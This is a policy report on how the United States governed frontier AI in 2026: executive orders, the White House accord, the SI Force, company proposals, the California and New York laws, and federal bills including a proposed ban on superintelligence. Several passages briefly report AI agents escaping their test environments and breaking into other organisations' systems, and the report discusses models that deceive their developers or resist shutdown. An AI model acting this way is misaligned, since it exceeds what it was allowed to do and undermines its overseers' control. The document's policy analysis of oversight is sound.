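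The NSA had already acted on 2 December, when it urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to newer encryption standards faster, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The next day, members of the administration's AI task force met companies to discuss a separate safety accord the companies had signed in September. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

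The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

None of this depended on Executive Order 14409, which covers access to a model in the weeks before release. The companies made these discoveries earlier, while testing models in house, and the order does not call for them to report what a model finds. The government learned of the weaknesses because two companies chose to tell it. If the Times is right, the NSA also went further than the order by trying to influence research. Officials might first learn of AGI in a similar way, rather than through the order, since a laboratory would probably use such a system for some time before selling it.

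### Whether this amounts to licensing

The United States does not formally license AI models, and no published rule requires companies to get permission before releasing one. People disagree about what happens in practice, and the disagreement does not follow party lines.

On the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, repeated its author's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of approval before release. It cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that consent after 12 June was hardly free because every developer knew what might follow a refusal.

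Critics on the right had predicted something like this. In May the James Madison Institute warned that if the White House vetted models, it would control a company's access to revenue and could demand concessions, perhaps including control over what a model is allowed to say. The institute thought CAISI's voluntary testing was enough. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that an administration could use the choice of trusted partners against companies it disliked. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of one party's national committee secretly getting a powerful new model before an election while the other party's does not. No evidence of anything like this has emerged.

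The administration defends the order first by citing its text, which explicitly rules out licensing. The 30-day limit also addresses the industry's main complaint. Sacks called it "a game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases. Kent Walker, a Google executive, welcomed the order as "an important step forward". In the Anthropic case, officials say they tried persuasion first.

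Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. It argues that the government has little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and most of the expertise is in private companies. In its view, the reviews mainly give officials early knowledge of what is coming, which is worth keeping private because it is useful for attack as well as defence. This is a fair argument for secret tests, but a weaker one for secrecy in the rest of the process, such as who qualifies as a trusted partner and how a company can challenge a decision.

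An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That would explain why the order is voluntary, but this limit does little to protect a company that would rather not sue. A lawsuit can take longer than the few months for which a model may be the best on the market. De Mooy thinks the laboratories have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

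Most of the evidence for licensing comes from four weeks in June and July. During those weeks the government stopped one company's models and delayed another's, and both companies needed its consent before they could sell freely. Nobody has reported a comparable block since, and both companies' newest models are on sale. In June the government showed that it could veto models at short notice. A licensing law would be more burdensome in one way, because every covered model would need approval. But companies would know in advance which models were covered and what requirements they had to meet, and they could appeal.

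Some of the same critics want the government to have more formal power, including the power to block a release. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, though through a better process. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order should have gone further, since a government test for dangerous capabilities is the foundation that a mandatory system would need. The Congressional Research Service notes that under the voluntary version, major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

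Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, CAISI would test models, and the export bureau could restrict one only on the basis of CAISI's written finding. To shut down a widely used model, the government would have to find broad and continuing harm and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The restriction would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. CAISI would need far more staff and money than it has. Companies might stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so could lead to a ban, so the proposal would not base the threshold for review on what they volunteer.

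## Agreements between the US government and AI companies

Since September 2026, the Trump administration has had a public agreement with the AI industry, in addition to the private dealings that put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 back on sale. Six company leaders signed the one-page accord, under which the companies check their own models. The commitment is voluntary, and no law enforces it. The accord is the nearest thing the United States has to a public-private partnership on AGI, but it leaves out most of what such a partnership would have to settle.

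### What a partnership on AGI would have to settle

AI companies use their newest models internally before selling them, so a partnership would need rules for models that no customer has seen. OpenAI concedes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for federal law, that policymakers have little insight into how much AI is already speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Executive Order 14409 gives the government access to a model only if the developer volunteers, and only in the weeks before release.

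Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. In response, more than 100 experts signed a letter in September calling for more independent oversight (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). The letter, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed, listed conditions the laboratories should meet first (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*). Outside evaluation is of little use if the companies decide what the evaluators can examine.

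Someone also has to judge whether a model is safe. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons, but CAISI has little money for the work. For outside auditors, the problem is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko finds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

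The power to stop training is harder to share, because a company that has finished training a dangerous model already has the model. So far only the companies have used this power. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The government's interventions in June concerned access to finished models, and no agreement lets officials order a halt to training.

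A company that pays for its own audits can replace its auditor, while public funding for audits depends on Congress. The government could also own part of the companies. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that senior officials had discussed buying stakes in the big AI companies, and that Altman had floated the idea of OpenAI giving the government shares. Government ownership would give taxpayers some of the profits from AGI, but it would also give the government a financial interest in releasing models it might need to block.

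### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from a second group that September, according to a fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect the weights of unreleased models, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and develop tools to help people recognise AI-generated content.

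In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored sixteen signatories on how well they kept these promises, judging by their public disclosures. The average score was about half the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The security scores are low partly because outsiders could check only what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero.

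At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies made stricter promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, each stating what level of risk the company considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. Taken literally, this is a promise to stop training, but each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it.

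Most of the large American laboratories published frameworks. Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline and then missed its own date for the final version. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without promptly publishing its safety test results. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. No one had the job of settling the dispute, so it went no further.

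These cases suggest that companies keep voluntary commitments most reliably when doing so costs little and is visible to outsiders, as with publishing a document. Securing model weights against a foreign intelligence service is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. Nobody outside the companies yet knows whether they would abandon an expensive model if their own framework required it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

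On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which both made commitments in 2023, did not sign.

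The accord's title is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The accord covers frontier models in general, and it doesn't mention AGI or set a capability level at which its promises take effect.

Each company promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models "during training and deployment", with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and ensures that the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and repairs any faults. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure that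 the problems get fixed.

The promise about breaking into systems was a response to recent incidents. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that, from July onwards, companies and journalists had described a series of cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. It also reports that OpenAI officials had known about at least one of these cases for weeks without disclosing it.

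The accord covers an earlier stage of AI development than Executive Order 14409, since it applies while a model is still in training. It would also lose much of its purpose if models never became capable enough to escape their developers' control, so it is closer to AGI policy than the order is.

The accord leaves almost everything else to the companies. As NDTV Profit notes, it has no penalties and does not settle who picks the auditors or which standards they apply. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and neither the government nor the public has a right to see the reports. A company that finds a fault must fix it, but the accord does not require it to stop training or delay a release, whatever the fault. Outsiders may find it harder to check compliance with this accord than with the 2023 commitments, which included a promise of public reporting.

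Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord states that it may later make sense to turn its four steps into law.

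The promises may already have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that mislead consumers, so it might have a case against a company that publicly promises an audit and never holds one. A lawsuit would be slow and uncertain, and the FTC would be punishing the company for its false statement, not for its unsafe model.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on Truth Social on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon under secretary for research Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times'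 *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Super Intelligence Force is based on the president's announcement and a charter. Congress passed no law to create it, so it has no statutory power of its own to inspect a model or fine a company. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has written one of the main AI bills, objected that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reported that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the role carried, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models.

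The group's main task is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by the first half of February 2027. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", the one most relevant to AGI.

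The task force's leaders talk as if it were a regulator. Clayton said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and he said the group was considering mandatory incident reports from AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Kupor told CNBC that officials would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify their findings and take enforcement action. Neither the accord nor the charter provides those powers, so they would have to come from existing agencies or from Congress.

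El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that nothing the White House had released by the time the group began gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The group has since taken on something like a supervisory role. On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on dates with them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement that Reuters quoted.

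*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes 31 December as a deadline that the SI Force set, while the White House statement presents it as a date the companies agreed to. The difference matters little in practice, because the statement includes no penalty for missing it. Still, a public date makes failure easy to see, since a reporter can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is.

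Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor might help write good standards, but it would then partly be judging its own work when it audited the company against them.

### What the companies asked governments for

The companies that signed the accord had spent much of 2026 asking for stronger measures. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, the same week Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The company argued that if AGI is to benefit everyone, "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". It proposed a law requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. Large developers would also hire independent auditors every year, and CAISI-certified assessors would examine their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

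Under the blueprint, CAISI would recommend changes to a model but could not approve or block its release. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline in the law, the developer could release the model without penalty. That protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, but it also means that Congress would weaken the rule if it cut CAISI's budget. The duty to report serious incidents covers models in use by customers, so an accident during a company's internal tests might not have to be reported.

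By September OpenAI was using stronger language, asking Congress for mandatory national rules that would apply according to a model's capabilities, with incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). "Gates" seems to mean that an evaluation could block a model's release, which would go beyond the June blueprint.

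In a later post on superintelligence, Altman and Brockman proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The post suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a common measure alongside other tests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Few proposals from industry come as close to a rule on AGI. A government that adopted it would need to check the measure carefully, since perplexity depends on which text a tester chooses, and a model that predicts text well may be good or bad at a dangerous task.

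Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by its members' fees. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. An AI body funded by fees but without compulsory membership and a public supervisor would add little to the regular meetings on standards that the accord already promises. Clayton, a former SEC chair, has also cited finance as an example because its regulators developed risk models with the industry.

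Amodei has gone further than the other chief executives on the pace of AI progress. His first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. The second part, published on 30 November, outlines possible legislation. Companies would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

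The waiting period is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps design the next and progress could become too fast for people to check. A fixed delay would give testers more time, but it would work only if they could use that time well and every leading developer had to wait. Amodei opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to outlaw superintelligence, replied that slowing down was not enough.

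Employees have also appealed to governments in an open letter, and some have warned that the newest models are becoming too powerful to control. Speaking up may be risky. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and one of them said they had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). This is one side's account and proves little, but the accord relies on internal teams that are willing to report bad news, and it contains no protection for them.

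### Self-policing and regulatory capture

Critics of these arrangements say that the companies have too little regulation. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. The two criticisms suggest different remedies, because more regulation might make matters worse if the industry shapes it.

The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) sets out the case against self-regulation. Advocates of regulation argue that the companies' assurances become less reliable every year because their systems are growing more autonomous while revealing less of their reasoning. On 3 December, senators questioned Huang, one of the accord's signatories, about how advanced chips might have reached China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said his conduct showed why Congress could not trust technology executives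 to regulate themselves.

Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a significant positive step" because every major American laboratory had accepted audits and reviews. He has a point, since the six now have deadlines and a board committee that cannot easily claim ignorance. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that voluntary promises are not enough and have asked for laws, which makes it harder to accuse them of using the accord to avoid regulation.

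But the laws AI companies ask for may suit the companies. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House, and thought it might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Amodei's outline six weeks later did include a government power to block models. The public criticism may have moved Anthropic, or the leaked draft may have been an opening proposal that it thought Congress could pass.

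OpenAI's blueprint contains a similar mix. It proposes that federal law override state laws on the same risks, so the company would not have to comply with several sets of rules. OpenAI responds to the charge of regulatory capture by proposing to limit the rules to the most capable systems, which would spare start-ups the cost, and by warning against "locking today's industry structure into law". Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed, and that common standards would stop careless developers from gaining an advantage over careful ones. They also say that OpenAI's September pause hurt its competitive position.

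Pauses of that kind are evidence of good faith, but weak evidence of what the companies will accept from others, because a company can end its own pause whenever it likes. Whether a company supports a rule that would let someone else block a release is better evidence. Amodei's November outline supports such a rule, while OpenAI's June blueprint leaves every release decision to the developer.

Even a sincere agreement to slow down may break antitrust law, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce can violate it. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm thinks the accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may raise the same concern. OpenAI has asked for legal certainty so that laboratories can work together on safety.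 Congress could provide that by statute and attach conditions, such as a public record of the companies' agreements.

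## Bills in Congress and laws in the states

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress for binding rules on frontier models, but Congress has passed none. The American laws that bind frontier developers come from the states. California's is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the federal government overrides it first.

### What California and New York require

California's law, SB 53, is milder than the bill its legislature first passed. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, is mostly about disclosure.

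It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as publishing a report with each new model.

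Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count even if no one is hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law also protects employees who report safety risks, and the state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, as TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) reported. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have the full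 set of duties.

SB 53 does not mention AGI, but it is partly AGI policy because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. It also fixes one weakness of the Seoul commitments, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The company still writes that framework, and the law does not let officials stop a release.

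New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law. It drops the ban on unsafe releases and cuts the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, less than California allows, and creates an office for the work in the state's Department of Financial Services.

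Illinois lawmakers have since passed a similar bill, SB 315, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can pass laws that override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to preempt state AI laws before there was a federal AI law to replace them. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt later that year, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

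President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The only state law the order cited as an example was a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination, which does not concern AGI.

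An executive order can't repeal a state law. The day after Trump signed his order, the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pointed out that only Congress could create a national framework that overrides the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The administration accepted this when it asked Congress for a law in March 2026. Its recommendations were more limited than the 2025 attempts. They called for overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", in favour of a light national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

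Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, had meanwhile spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and he found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to LawAI (2026), the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her. On 4 June the two representatives published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

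The draft would have preempted state laws on how companies build models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Besides the frontier safety laws, it would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. That law has no size threshold, so it also applies to start-ups and open-source developers.

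The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The act therefore continues the June draft rather than competing with it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

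The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10^26 threshold as California, and counts any computation a developer later uses to modify the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must give a licensed outside body continuing access to its records so it can judge whether the company is controlling the risks.

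Because the upper tiers have revenue tests, a laboratory that sold nothing and worked only towards superintelligence would stay out of them however many billions it spent. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could still order it to stop.

The computation threshold has a different problem. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if chips get cheaper and ordinary models start to exceed it. But developers also learn to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model might later fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover that model.

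The bill's standard for acceptable risk is also odd. Licensed assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. That is a sensible way to judge a drug, but if developers expect a system to cure diseases and transform the economy, its estimated benefits could be large enough to justify almost any risk. The bill leaves assessors to decide how realistic the developer's forecasts are.

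In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A preliminary order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

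Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration arguably used export controls for that purpose with Fable 5 in June. It could no longer do so, though it might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as access by foreigners.

The bill's weak point is its trigger, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is already a matter of probability. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes this objection to several recent proposals, including California's plan of 18 November for state safety standards. An emergency power is of little use if nobody knows what evidence would justify using it or has tested the shutdown procedure.

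Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates regulation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no channel for reporting violations, such as the one California's law provides. The timetable is also slow, since large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. At the pace METR currently measures, the length of task that models can do would double about three times in that year.

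The bill doesn't mention AGI, but it comes closer to the subject than SB 53 does. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, and the emergency power would cover models that no customer has used.

### Rival bills and the power to block a model

The other proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model and when. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier laboratories to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties. Maloy also promised "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger", according to the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan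 AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It names neither the regulator nor a threshold, and the sponsors are still collecting advice on the text. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, in which the federal standards institute would run a process for testing models.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, co-sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep a working way to shut down any system that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

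Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that the bill would not have covered the break-in, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. An early accident with AGI could easily begin in an internal test too.

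The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, is the bipartisan bill closest to licensing. The National Security Agency would examine each covered model for up to 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a model go on sale without waiting for a review unless the government could show an emergency.

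Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, it would provide oversight of the "most advanced" and most dangerous AI development. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies, and for a law requiring every company to accept them, not only those that volunteered. Monitors inside a company could see a model long before its release, which would help with the cases that Lieu's bill leaves out. Their power to do more than watch would depend on who receives their reports and what that person may order.

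In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were discussing a possible AI law with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The law would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send in government auditors. Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a model.

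### Floor or ceiling for the states

The FRONTIER Act as introduced bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, which would prevent states from requiring more than the federal rules do in these areas. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, though the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force.

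The argument for a federal ceiling is that a model is the same product in every state, so several sets of audits and reports cost money without making the model safer. That argument is stronger for paperwork than for safety standards. Congress is bad at updating standards, and if it left a weak one in place, a ceiling would stop California from correcting the mistake.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want a federal minimum that states could exceed. Lieu accepts preemption in principle but would reject a federal maximum. Trahan has moved in the same direction, publishing a revised plan on 19 November that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The plan would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, who cite Politico. These rules would make it much more clearly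 AGI policy. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go on without him, though she would then lose the Republican who gave the bill its best claim to bipartisan support.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing a model and would need its approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

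*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Bernie Sanders's office, counts a system as superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also counts if it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government.

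The word "match" makes this a definition of AGI, since most researchers keep "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability. Senator Rounds's 2025 bill defined AGI in almost the same terms. The definition may even cover products already on sale, because it does not specify which humans a system has to match or how many tasks make a broad range. A prosecutor could point out that today's best models write software and prove theorems, while a defence lawyer could point to the office work they still get wrong. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, so the sponsors presumably intend a narrower reading.

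Vagueness is a serious defect in a criminal law. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. American courts can strike down criminal statutes that do not give people fair warning of what is illegal. The department could reduce the vagueness by writing detailed rules, if Congress let it define the offence more precisely.

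It would also be hard to know when someone had committed the crime. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but no such measurement exists for superintelligence. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it during or after training, and good tests do not yet exist for several human faculties. A company could therefore break the law before its own staff knew. The phrase "can easily be modified" makes violations even harder to detect, since testers would also have to work out what the model could do with further training or better tools.

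The bill partly deals with this by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Officials could test for many of these, but current models already meet some of them, so the list, read literally, would outlaw the leading models of 2026. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of its shorter internal research tasks, and AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems.

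The pause and the approval process would be easier to enforce than the ban. Officials can check whether a company has filed a plan without defining superintelligence, and the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But the department would still need a definition of advanced AI, and the sponsors' summary does not include one. The bill would therefore probably work as a moratorium followed by licensing, with the ban serving as a statement of purpose.

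American law also can't stop a laboratory in another country. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence everywhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

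Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards is in place. Recursive self-improvement would be easier to define than matching human cognition, though regulators would still have to distinguish a model that improves itself from one that only helps its engineers write code.

### The path through the new Congress

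None of these bills is law. Any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a floor vote in December on a single bill combining the pieces of the June draft.

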